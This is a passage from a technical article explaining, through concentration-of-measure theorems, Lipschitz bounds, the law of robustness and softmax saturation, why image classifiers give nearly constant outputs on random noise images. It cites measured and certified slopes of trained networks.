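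The argument also works for a k-dimensional slice through k + 1 noise images. Allow half of the tolerance t for the net and the other half for the gaps. The gaps can then have a width proportional to t√n/L. The slice itself has a width proportional to √n, so the two factors of √n cancel, and the net needs at most about (CL/t)ᵏ points for some constant C. The union bound gives a total failure probability of at most

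(CL/t)ᵏ · e^(−πnt²/(4L²)).

The number of points in the net grows exponentially with k, while the failure probability at each point shrinks exponentially with n, so their product stays small as long as k is below a constant times n(t/L)²/log(L/t). For fixed L and t, a slice's dimension can therefore be proportional to n and the slice can still follow the common pattern at every point.

Classifier outputs can vary more across higher-dimensional slices than across planes, because these slices include images with lower contrast. The centroid of k + 1 noise images has a contrast of 0.289/√(k + 1). With 100 corner images, that is only 0.029, so the slice ranges from full noise to almost plain grey.

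### The Dvoretzky–Milman theorem

The contrast pattern disappears if every point of the slice has the same contrast. The images with a given contrast around mid-grey form a sphere, and a random flat slice through its centre meets it in a lower-dimensional sphere, which is a circle if the slice is a plane. Milman's form of Dvoretzky's theorem shows that a smooth function is nearly constant on most of these lower-dimensional spheres.

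Klartag gives a modern version. Let f be a function on the unit sphere in n dimensions that changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, and let M be its mean. Choose a k-dimensional subspace at random, with

k ≤ c·n(t/Λ)².

Then f stays within t of M at every point of the sphere in the subspace, except with probability at most C·e^(−c′n(t/Λ)²). Here c, c′ and C are constants that do not depend on f or n. Applying this result to a norm, which measures how far a body extends in each direction, gives Dvoretzky's theorem about convex bodies.

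To apply the theorem to images, we place the origin at mid-grey. Noise images lie about √(n/12) from it, so shrinking their sphere to radius 1 turns K into Λ = L/√12. The largest guaranteed dimension is then a constant times nt²/L², or equivalently t²/K². The usual summary, "a dimension proportional to n", therefore holds only if L stays fixed as n grows, because the guaranteed dimension doesn't grow if K stays fixed.

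Barvinok (2005), in *Math 710*, constructs a random subspace by drawing k vectors of independent Gaussian numbers and taking all their linear combinations. A plane through mid-grey and two images of Gaussian noise is therefore the kind of slice the theorem covers. On such a plane, a smooth network's output is nearly constant along each circle around mid-grey but can change from one circle to the next, so the plot can show concentric rings.

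A triangle with three Gaussian corner images behaves similarly, since a weighted average of Gaussian images is also Gaussian, with a distribution that depends only on s. With uniform noise, averaging also changes the shape of the distribution. Pixel values are uniformly distributed at the corners, have a triangular distribution at the midpoints of the sides, and are nearly Gaussian at the centroid. A network that reacts to very dark and very bright pixels could respond to this change in shape as well as to the contrast.

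The proof follows the covering argument, with one simplification. Schechtman (2011), in *Euclidean sections of convex bodies*, starts with a fixed subspace and a net on its sphere, then rotates both at random. This sends each net point to a uniformly random point of the full sphere. The output therefore has the same mean at every net point, and no pattern of medians can appear. Lévy's inequality bounds the failure probability at each point by 2e^(−t²n/(2Λ²)), and a net with spacing t needs at most (3/t)ᵏ points.

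These constants are explicit, so the bound can be checked numerically. For CIFAR-10-sized images with L up to about 1.8, combining the inequality with a net along the circle shows that, with 99 per cent probability, the output stays within 0.05 of a single value on the whole circle of radius 16.

A single net gives a dimension of order nt²/log(1/t) for Λ = 1. Aubrun, Szarek and Werner write in *Hastings's additivity counterexample via Dvoretzky's theorem* (2010) that this was essentially Milman's original argument. They credit Yehoram Gordon with removing the logarithm and Schechtman with a later proof based on concentration of measure.

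Klartag's version of the proof gets its improvement by comparing nearby points more carefully. The Lipschitz condition allows the outputs at two points x and y to differ by up to Λ‖x − y‖, but after a random rotation the difference is usually only about Λ‖x − y‖/√n. Klartag uses a sequence of nets, each twice as fine as the one before. The finer nets have more points, but the steps between them are shorter, and the total change along the sequence stays below a constant times t. Schechtman's notes also contain an example by Tadeusz Figiel showing that no proof can improve the dependence on t² in Milman's theorem.

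Some versions require a symmetry that image classifiers don't have. *High dimension and symmetries in quantum information theory* (2016) gives the same dimension, a constant times nt²/L², but only for functions that take equal values at x and −x. With mid-grey at the origin, −x is the photographic negative of x, and there is no reason to expect a classifier to give both the same output. Klartag's version does not require this symmetry.

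### Constant outputs and constant labels

These results all concern outputs, but the 2022 plots show labels. The label of a single noise image is fixed if one class's median output exceeds every other class's by more than 2t. On a slice, the same class must have that lead at all weights. For ten outputs with L = 1, the covering argument implies that the deviations are small for all classes at once, except with probability about 4 × 10⁻⁴.

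A smooth network can have a boundary on a random slice in two ways. First, the medians of two classes can cross as the contrast changes, as in the two-class example above. The boundary then appears in almost the same place in every slice. Second, two classes can be nearly tied. Suppose Frog has a median of 0.310 and Automobile has a median of 0.305. With L = 1, each output can have a standard deviation of up to 0.007 over noise images, which is enough to reverse their order. The boundary then moves from slice to slice, although every output is almost constant.

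This distinction helps explain ViT's mix of Frog and Automobile labels. If two corners of the same slice have different labels, the contrast pattern can't be the reason, because all corners share the same medians. Either the two classes are nearly tied or the network is too steep for the bound. DenseNet's uniform Bird label would follow from smooth outputs if Bird's median were clearly the highest at every contrast on the plot, from 0.167 to 0.40.

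The output can also vary across a slice where the label is constant. If the threshold in the two-class example is 0.15 instead of 0.2, every point of a random triangle has the label "high contrast", and the plot is a single colour. The output still falls from 0.64 at the corners to 0.52 at the centroid, the same drop as before.

### Shuffled photographs

Shuffled photographs need a different theorem, because shuffling puts a fixed collection of pixel values in random order, so the pixels aren't independent. Bernard Maurey proved a concentration theorem for random permutations in the 1970s. For any set containing half of all the permutations of n items, nearly every remaining permutation differs from some member of the set in at most a moderate multiple of √n positions.

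Maurey's theorem counts positions, while a network's smoothness concerns Euclidean distance. Two images that differ in h values are at most √h apart, because no value changes by more than 1. For the output to change by t, the images must be at least t/K apart, so they must differ in at least (t/K)² values. Maurey's failure probability has the form 2e^(−ch²/n) for some constant c, and substituting h = (t/K)² gives

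2e^(−cn(t/L)⁴).

For fixed L, this bound also falls exponentially with n, so smooth functions of shuffled images become nearly constant as n grows. But the fourth power makes the bound far weaker than the one for uniform noise. With L = 1, t = 0.05 and a CIFAR-10-sized image, n(t/L)² is 7.7, while n(t/L)⁴ is only 0.02, which is too small for the bound to guarantee anything.

Some of this weakness is real. Suppose we shuffle an image of 3,072 values, half of them 0 and half 1. Let f be K times the distance to the nearest arrangement whose top half contains no more 1s than its bottom half. About half of all shuffles already satisfy this, so f is 0 for them. In about one shuffle in six, the top half has at least 13 more 1s than its even share of 768, so the nearest such arrangement is more than 5 units away and f is above 5K. With uniform noise, by contrast, 99 per cent of outputs lie within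 1.03K of the median.

Photographs usually contain many intermediate pixel values, so most swaps change the image less than swapping a 0 and a 1 does. The classifier's outputs may therefore stay closer to their medians across shuffles of a photograph. Even then, the medians would depend on which photographs supplied the pixels. Concentration over permutations can explain why repeated shuffles of the same three photographs give similar slices, but not why slices made from different photographs would share a label.

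## How smooth trained networks are

For an image the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the lemma keeps 99 per cent of noise images within 0.05 of the median output only if L is below about 2.7. The version for a whole triangle needs an L below about 1.3. A single adversarial perturbation can show that a network is far above both limits. Suppose a change of length 0.25 moves the probability of Frog from 0.9 to 0.1. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, this is a change of about 0.0045 in each, or roughly one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. By the definition of K,

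K ≥ (0.9 − 0.1)/0.25 = 3.2, and so L ≥ 3.2 × 55.4 = 177.

With K = 3.2, the lemma is still true for this network but too weak to be useful. Even the exact Gaussian tail allows 97 per cent of noise images to have outputs more than 0.05 from the median. The band guaranteed to contain 99 per cent of the outputs extends 3.3 to either side of the median, while a probability can only range from 0 to 1.

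L = 2.7 corresponds to K = 0.049. At that slope, the output needs a distance of at least 16.4 to fall from 0.9 to 0.1, slightly more than the distance from a noise image to plain grey. A network smooth enough for the lemma would therefore have no adversarial perturbations in the usual sense.

### Logits and probabilities

Most published measurements of K are for logits, the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities. The softmax function does this by setting the probability of class k to e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes, where z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits. Researchers usually treat all the logits as one vector and measure how far it moves per unit of distance in the input.

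The slope of a probability p with respect to the logits is at most √2·p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.354. An upper bound on K for the logits therefore gives an upper bound about a third as large for each probability. Lower bounds don't carry over, because the factor can be much smaller than 0.354. At an image with a probability of 0.999, it is at most 0.0014, so a logit slope of 106 would mean a probability slope of at most 0.15. The adversarial calculation avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities themselves.

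The scale of the logits is also arbitrary. Dividing them all by 1,000 changes no label or decision boundary, but it makes K a thousand times smaller and pushes all ten probabilities towards 0.1. The lemma could then apply easily even if the label plot were full of stripes. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues object to Lipschitz constants of score functions for this reason.

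To tell whether the label is likely to change, we need to compare the slope with the winning class's lead. Suppose Bird's logit exceeds Frog's by a median of m over noise images, and this lead has Lipschitz constant K. By the isoperimetric inequality, Frog's logit exceeds Bird's on at most a fraction 1 − Φ(√(2π)·m/K) of noise images. This bound is below 1 per cent when m is at least 0.93K. Rescaling the logits changes m and K by the same factor, so it doesn't affect this condition.

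### Upper bounds from the layers

The simplest upper bound on K multiplies the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) gives the rules for finding these constants. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix has a constant equal to the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. A residual block adds its input to the output of the layers inside it, so its constant is at most 1 larger than that of those layers combined.

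This product is usually far larger than K, because it is calculated as if each layer received its input in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose one layer stretches horizontal distances tenfold and shrinks vertical ones to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their norms is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so K is 1. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope Khromov and Singh could find. It was already around 10²⁷ before training.

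LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives much tighter bounds by treating the layers together. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains it as an optimisation problem:

1. A ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. If its input changes by a and its output by b, then b(a − b) can't be negative.
2. Write down this inequality for every ReLU in the network, and give each one an adjustable non-negative weight.
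3. Find the smallest t for which the weighted inequalities guarantee that the squared change in the network's output is at most t times the squared change in its input. Then K is at most √t.

The third step is a semidefinite program, which computers can solve efficiently at moderate sizes, but its matrix grows with the network's depth. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a faster variant called ECLipsE gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) restricts the calculation to a small region of input space. As the region shrinks, the upper bound approaches the true slope there.

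Finding K exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Once we know which ReLUs are on, the network is a linear function whose slope is easy to compute. But K is the largest slope over all the on-off patterns that some input produces, and 1,000 ReLUs have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several exact methods, including mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound search, all of which take exponential time.

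### Lower bounds from measured slopes

Any slope measured in the cube is a lower bound on K. Khromov and Singh computed the gradient of the logits at every training image and took the largest. They also used a standard adversarial attack to move each image by at most 0.5, measured the gradient at the new point, and divided the change in the logits by the distance moved. The table gives their results for five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, using Euclidean distance. The width is the number of filters in the first layer.

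| Width | Largest gradient at training images | Largest gradient at perturbed images | Largest change per unit along a perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 140 | 118 |
| 7 | 634 | 658 | 507 |
| 10 | 756 | 739 | 601 |
| 20 | 172 | 173 | 141 |
| 30 | 124 | 129 | 103 |
| 40 | 106 | 102 | 87 |

Even the smoothest of these networks is far too steep to guarantee constant labels. If its logit vector has K = 106, the difference between two logits can have a slope of up to 150. The winning class would then need a median lead of about 140 logits over each rival to guarantee that it outscores that rival on 99 per cent of noise images.

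On ImageNet, the largest gradient for a ResNet18 averaged 262 over random subsets of 400,000 training images. Khromov and Singh normalised the pixel values by dividing each colour channel by about 0.225, so the slope is about 1,150 logits per unit on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

These lower bounds seem to be much closer to the true K than the products are. In a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, Khromov and Singh could sample the whole region densely and found a maximum slope of 144. The maximum at the training points alone was 136, and the product was 389. For the ResNet18, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the steepest gradients. The slopes at these blends were higher overall, but by less than a factor of two. This search stayed close to photographs, so a steeper spot could exist elsewhere.

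### Steep only near the data?

The lemma uses a single K for the whole cube, so one steep spot beside one photograph is enough to make K too large for the lemma to be useful. But photographs occupy almost none of the cube's volume, and a network could in principle be steep near them and gentle everywhere else.

In that case, a weaker version of the lemma would still work. Suppose some set of images fills 99.9 per cent of the cube, and the outputs for any two images in it differ by at most K′ times the distance between them. A standard extension theorem then extends the network's values on this set to a function on the whole cube with Lipschitz constant K′. The lemma applies to that function, and the network can differ from it on at most 0.1 per cent of noise images. The explanation would therefore still hold if K′ is small, however the network behaves near the photographs.

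We can't determine whether K′ is small from slopes measured at photographs. Khromov and Singh ran one test away from the data, using small fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D, a dataset of signals with 40 values each. Adding Gaussian noise to the signals barely changed the largest slope. This is evidence against the networks being much steeper at the data than around it, but results in 40 dimensions are weak evidence about a space with 3,072.

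### Networks trained to be smooth

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images, means that an attacker needs larger perturbations. If the shortest change that takes a probability from 0.9 to 0.1 grows from 0.25 to 2, the lower bound on K falls from 3.2 to 0.4, which is still eight times the 0.049 that the lemma requires. K could also be larger than 0.4, since a stronger attack might find a shorter path. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) makes the same point about defences tested only against known attacks.

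Other networks come with a proven upper bound on their Lipschitz constant. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) describes a training method that tightened the bound for a CIFAR-10 network from 35.45 to 13.58. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same method gave a bound of 10.3 with 97.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 140.6 and 96.5 per cent for an ordinary network. The certified bounds were much larger on ImageNet, ranging from about 52,500 to 196,000 for ResNet18.

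In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, both to 45 per cent accuracy. The constrained network had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the ordinary one had 7,618.8. They measured distance as a root mean square over coordinates. With 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, multiplying by √(10/3,072) gives Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435.

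Hu and colleagues go further with LipNeXt, a design whose outputs change by at most 1 per unit of distance in the input. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, and the product of the layer norms is a tight bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The design scales to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. Dividing an image's lead (the top class's score minus the runner-up's) by the Lipschitz constant of that lead gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the label.

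In the next table, we convert these bounds into limits for a single probability and apply the exact Gaussian tail with a tolerance of 0.05. For the third row, we assume that the whole logit vector has K = 1 and is followed by an ordinary softmax.

| Network | Bound on K, logits | Bound on K, one probability | Noise images that may stray by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained CIFAR-10 network | 13.58 | 4.8 | 98% |
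| Constrained fully connected network | 0.87 | 0.31 | 68% |
| 1-Lipschitz network | 1 | 0.35 | 72% |
| Needed for a 99% guarantee | 0.14 | 0.049 | 1% |

Even these networks aren't smooth enough for the lemma to guarantee near-constant probabilities, but their labels could still be nearly constant. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the difference between two logits has a slope of at most √2, so if the top class had a median lead of only 1.3 logits over a rival, the network would assign the rival's label to less than 1 per cent of noise images. Such a network could therefore have single-colour noise plots for the reason Somepalli and colleagues gave.

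### Transformers

The Vision Transformer in the 2022 plots is harder to bound than the convolutional networks because its attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each patch's vector with a weighted average over all patches. The weights come from a softmax of dot products between the vectors, and these dot products grow with the square of the vectors' size.

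Suppose a layer has three one-number patches, at 0, s and −s, and no learned weights. The first patch has a dot product of 0 with all three, so its output is their plain average, 0. Moving the first patch slightly toward one of the distant patches gives that patch more weight and the other less. The slope of the first patch's output at 0 is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 1 for s = 1 and 67 for s = 10, and grows without limit as s increases.

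Pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so a Vision Transformer built from smooth operations has a finite Lipschitz constant K on the cube. Bounding K with the product rule also requires a bound on how large the vectors inside the network become. Khromov and Singh report only lower bounds on K for their Vision Transformers.

Newhouse and colleagues changed the architecture to obtain a bound. They divided the dot products by the dimension of the vectors instead of its square root, and they removed layer normalisation, which rescales each vector. They also replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, because an ordinary sum can double the bound at every layer, even when the block inside it has a constant of 1.

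With these changes, a small transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60 per cent accuracy at predicting the next token with a bound below 2. On web text, a network with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 reached 21.2 per cent, compared with 39.4 per cent for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. That bound is a poor estimate of the network's real slope, because the largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline.

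*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) reviews other attempts to control attention, many aimed at certified robustness in vision. LipNeXt avoids attention and mixes information between neighbouring patches by shifting parts of their vectors sideways, which preserves distances exactly.

### Networks with random weights

Training makes networks steeper. Khromov and Singh found that the largest gradient of a fully connected network with 256 hidden units grew 63-fold between the random starting weights and the end of training. With 65,536 hidden units, it grew 40-fold.

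The starting point is already steep. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with a single output and Gaussian weights, scaled so that each hidden layer preserves the length of a vector on average. If the layers are wide enough and have no bias terms, then with high probability K is within a constant factor of

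√(n·ln(eh)),

where h is the number of hidden layers. Some earlier upper bounds grew exponentially with depth, and another, for very wide networks without bias terms, grew slowly with the width of the layers. This one doesn't depend on width and grows only very slowly with depth. For CIFAR-10 inputs, the formula gives 55 for one hidden layer and 90 for five. With random biases, the lower bound still holds, but the best upper bound grows with the square root of the depth.

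So the lemma doesn't guarantee flat outputs for these random networks either. With K near 55, the theorem only limits the output's standard deviation over noise images to about 22. We can find the actual standard deviation by averaging over the random weights of a very wide network. With one hidden layer it is about 15, fairly close to the limit. With five it is about 11, even though K, the steepest slope, is larger, so a small K can't be why depth flattens these outputs over noise.

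### The law of robustness

Networks might be steep because of how we train them, or because any network that fits its data has to be. Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a result of the second kind. Suppose a network with p parameters fits N examples with noisy labels. Then, up to a constant and logarithmic factors, L must be at least

γ·√(Nn/p),

where γ is how far the network's mean squared error falls below the noise level in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke state the bound for inputs of length about 1. Rescaling the unit cube to a diameter of 1 turns K into L, so on the unit cube itself the lower limit for K is γ·√(N/p).

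The theorem has three main assumptions. The inputs must come from a distribution on which smooth functions concentrate, or from a mixture of such distributions. The labels must contain some randomness, and the network must depend smoothly on its parameters, whose sizes can grow at most polynomially with N and n.

The proof uses the same concentration as the lemma. It is easiest to follow when the inputs are noise images from the unit cube, coin flips decide the labels, and the network must fit every label exactly:

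1. Fix one function f before drawing the data. The images where f is 1 and those where f is 0 are at least 1/K apart.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, two sets that far apart can't both be large. The smaller one has a volume of at most e^(−πn/(4L²)).
3. If half of the N labels are 1 and half are 0, then N/2 independent images must all land in that smaller set. The probability of this is at most e^(−πNn/(8L²)).
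4. Now allow a choice among M functions. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most M times as large.
5. This total is tiny unless L is at least about √(πNn/(8·ln M)). Rounding each parameter to a fine grid turns a network with p parameters into a finite family, with ln M roughly equal to p times a logarithm.

For 50,000 noise images of CIFAR-10 size, L must be at least 7.8 if ln M is one million, and at least 2.5 if it is ten million. A small network that memorises random labels on noise is therefore too steep for the lemma, whatever the training method.

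A large enough network can avoid this limit, as an example from Bubeck and Sellke shows. Their function has a cone-shaped bump around each training image, with its height set by the label, and is 0 everywhere else. If the training images are CIFAR-10-sized noise, they are about 22.6 apart, so bumps of radius 10 don't overlap. The function then fits all 50,000 labels with K = 0.1 and L = 5.5, using about 154 million parameters to store the images and labels. A plane through three new noise images misses every bump, so a plot of the function on that plane is flat and shows none of them.

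Applying the law to photographs takes more guesswork, because nobody knows how well photographs satisfy the concentration assumption. Bubeck and Sellke replace the number of pixels with a much smaller effective dimension and estimate that a robust ImageNet network would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, though they call their estimates "highly speculative". The robustly trained networks of the time had between 10⁸ and 10⁹ parameters.

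Experiments find that larger networks are smoother once they can fit all their training data. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks and ResNets of increasing width on CIFAR images, some with wrong labels. The product bound peaked near the width at which the networks first fitted every label, then fell. Khromov and Singh's CIFAR-10 table shows the same pattern. From width 10 to width 40, the number of parameters rises from about 39,000 to 609,000, which lowers the law's limit by a factor of four, while the largest gradient falls by a factor of seven.

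In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), Gamba, Englesson and colleagues studied network outputs around individual training images. When a small network barely managed to fit a wrong label, its output changed sharply near the image. Large networks confidently predicted the wrong label throughout a region around the image, much like the wide bumps in Bubeck and Sellke's example.

Two results from 2026 relax the law's assumptions. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) removes the limit on parameter sizes for networks with one hidden layer of w ReLUs. For inputs of length about 1, the Lipschitz constant must still be at least of order γ·√(N/w), up to one logarithmic factor. The original proof covers the space of possible weights with a grid, which is impossible if weights can be arbitrarily large, so Shmalo covers the space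 of functions instead. Each ReLU puts a kink in the function along a flat surface, and kinks on different surfaces can't cancel each other. A function with a small Lipschitz constant can therefore have only mild kinks, however large the weights are. The result doesn't extend to deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer counterexample with unbounded weights. For smooth activation functions, the question remains open at most widths.

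The theorem of von Berg and colleagues concerns labels directly, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect it. They replace K with the average distance from an input, drawn from the data distribution, to the decision boundary. For a finite family of classifiers under similar assumptions, this distance must be small if a classifier fits noisy labels with about as many parameters as examples. Converted to the unit cube, the distance is at most of order 1, while two CIFAR-10-sized noise images are 22.6 apart. Larger average distances require more parameters, up to about Nn. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both the average distance and test accuracy grew with network width. The theorem also covers classifiers with no finite Lipschitz constant, including those built on standard attention.

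## Other reasons outputs are constant far from data

Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have a K far too large for the lemma to guarantee anything, yet their plots over noise are nearly uniform. Four other mechanisms could flatten them: gradients that are small at most inputs, a softmax that hides changes in the logits, a drift towards a default output as inputs become less like the training data, and a bias towards one class that exists before training. More than one can operate in the same network.

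### Small gradients at typical inputs

The Poincaré inequality uses the average slope over the cube instead of the steepest one, K. If x is a uniform noise image and ∇f is the gradient of the output, then

Var f ≤ E‖∇f‖²/π².

Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, give the version for one coordinate. If u is a smooth function on [0,1] with an average of 0, the average of u² is at most 1/π² times the average squared slope. Three more steps extend this to the cube:

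1. Hold every coordinate except xᵢ fixed. Along that line, the variance of f is at most 1/π² times the average squared slope in xᵢ.
2. Average this over all positions of the other coordinates. The left-hand side is now the part of the variance that involves xᵢ, either alone or in combination with other coordinates.
3. Add up the n results. Every part of the variance involves at least one coordinate, so the left-hand sides add up to at least Var f. The squared slopes add up to ‖∇f‖².

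The constant is the best possible, because f(x) = ½ + ½cos(πx₁) makes the two sides equal.

Suppose an output has a slope of 1,000 within 10 units of any of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and 0.01 everywhere else. Its K is 1,000, too large for the lemma to be useful. But these neighbourhoods fill less than 10⁻³⁸⁸ of the cube, so the root-mean-square gradient is still 0.01 and the output's standard deviation is at most 0.0032. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 0.4 per cent of noise images have an output more than 0.05 from the mean.

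For a 99 per cent guarantee with the same tolerance, the root-mean-square gradient must be below 0.0157. This is lower than the lemma's limit of 0.049 on K because Chebyshev's inequality gives a much looser bound than a Gaussian tail. But the condition can still hold when the function has rare steep spots. It also extends to slices. At a point with weights a, b and c, the variance over random triplets is at most s²/π² times the average squared gradient there.

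A similar condition applies to labels. The Bird logit exceeds the Frog logit on at least 99 per cent of noise images if its average lead is at least 3.2 times the root-mean-square gradient of that lead.

Gradients at noise images may not always be this small. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, found nearly the opposite pattern on MNIST. They took a fully connected network that classified every training digit correctly and measured the gradient of its class probabilities along ellipses in input space. Some ellipses passed through three training digits, while others were random and almost certainly stayed far from real data. The gradient dropped sharply near the training digits and stayed at a steady, higher level along the random ellipses.

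The softmax could cause part of that drop, since a network is usually very confident about its training digits, and its output probabilities change little with the input when it is confident. But Novak and colleagues also counted how often hidden units switched on or off along each path, which doesn't involve the softmax, and found the same pattern. Their result is evidence against the assumption that networks are steep only near photographs. It may not hold for CIFAR-10 convolutional networks, which have a different architecture and about four times as many inputs.

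Small typical gradients can't explain near-constant outputs in untrained networks. For the random ReLU networks of Dirksen and colleagues, the root-mean-square gradient at any fixed input is √n, or about 55, at every depth. By the Poincaré inequality, the standard deviation over noise is then at most 17.6, which is not far above the actual value of about 15 with one hidden layer. Individual gradients can differ a lot from this average. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) reports earlier work showing that the slope at a fixed point in a fixed direction has a log-normal distribution in the limit, which has a long upper tail.

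A function can have large gradients and still vary little. The function 0.5 + 0.01·sin(1000x₁) has a root-mean-square slope of about 7, but its standard deviation is only 0.007, because each rise is quickly followed by a fall. Real networks may have some small, rapid fluctuations like these. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the largest local slope was about a thousand times the empirically computed Lipschitz constant. Slopes were that large only in a small neighbourhood of each image.

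### Large logit gaps and the softmax

The softmax turns a large lead in logits into a probability close to 1, and while the lead stays large, changes in it barely affect the probability. Suppose that on noise images, a two-class network's logit for Bird is on average 10 higher than its logit for Frog, with a standard deviation of 2. Within two standard deviations of the average, the lead ranges from 6 to 14, but the probability of Bird only ranges from 0.9975 to just under 1.

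The softmax never changes which class has the highest score, so it can flatten a plot of probabilities but not a plot of labels. The labels in this example are uniform because the top class's lead is large compared with how much it varies, which the softmax doesn't explain.

For ReLU networks, large leads are unavoidable far enough from the origin. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if you multiply almost any input x by a growing factor α, the probability of some class approaches 1. Their proof is short:

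1. A ReLU network divides input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and its logits are linear functions of the input within each region.
2. A ray from the origin can't leave a convex region and come back to it. With finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
3. From there on, the logit of class k is α·(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where the vector vₖ and the number aₖ are fixed.
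4. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls ahead of every other class by an amount proportional to α, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical vectors vₖ in the same region. Such a match would be unlikely in a trained network.

But multiplying an image by a large α takes it outside the cube, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues point out. They measured how far they had to scale uniform noise before a network became 99.9 per cent confident. They also measured confidence on unscaled noise, half of it uniform and half made by shuffling the pixels of training images. They blurred this noise and then stretched its contrast, so it has more spatial structure than the noise in a random slice. The next table gives average confidence, meaning the probability of the top class. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers,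 and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Training data | Confidence on test images | Confidence on blurred noise | Highest confidence found near blurred noise | Median α for 99.9% confidence on uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 9.9 |

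Saturation is probably not the main reason for flat outputs in these four networks, although it could be in others. The typical uniform noise image isn't saturated in any of them, since it needs scaling before it reaches 99.9 per cent confidence. Even at a confidence of 0.825, a probability can still change by up to 0.20 per unit of change in the logits, compared with a maximum of 0.354.

Hein and colleagues also produced saturated images inside the cube by scaling the CIFAR-10 noise and clipping it back to the range from 0 to 1. The network was more than 95 per cent confident on 99.9 per cent of these images. Scaling by 8.1 pushes about 88 per cent of the pixel values above 1, so the clipped image is mostly white with dark specks. Uniform sampling would practically never produce such an image.

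Longer training may increase saturation. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) kept training networks well past their best test loss. As training continued, the loss gradient became tiny at more and more inputs far from the decision boundary, and many of these gradients came out as exactly zero. They warn that sampling the whole cube may run into the same problem. A saturated softmax would produce such zeros even if the logits still changed steeply with the input, because in 32-bit arithmetic the winning probability rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads by about 17.

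For the table's fourth column, Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the most confident prediction they could reach by changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. They then trained a second CIFAR-10 network to give every class a probability of 0.1 on blurred noise. Its average confidence on new noise of this kind was 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes, so it gave every class almost the same probability. Its test error was 8.87 per cent, the same as the first network's. Yet the same search near the noise images reached an average confidence of 0.985. Outputs can therefore be constant over random samples while very different outputs lie nearby, and a classifier's accuracy doesn't determine what it outputs on noise.

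### Drift towards a default answer

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* describes a mechanism that depends on training. The researchers found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions move towards what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network couldn't see its input. With the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the share of each class in the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is 0.1 for every class.

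They tested this with convolutional networks on seven image datasets and a transformer on a dataset of Amazon reviews. To measure how unusual a set of test inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 means the classifier couldn't tell them apart, and 1 means it always could. They also measured how far the network's predictions were from the optimal constant solution, averaged over five training runs. This distance shrank as the score rose, and the trend was similar for classification, for predicting rewards, and for predicting a number along with its uncertainty.

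The closest of their experiments to a random slice added more and more noise to CIFAR-10 pictures of automobiles. The average prediction moved towards an even split among the ten classes. Inside the network, they found the following:

1. The later layers respond mainly to a small set of directions, and the internal vectors for training images lie mostly along those directions.
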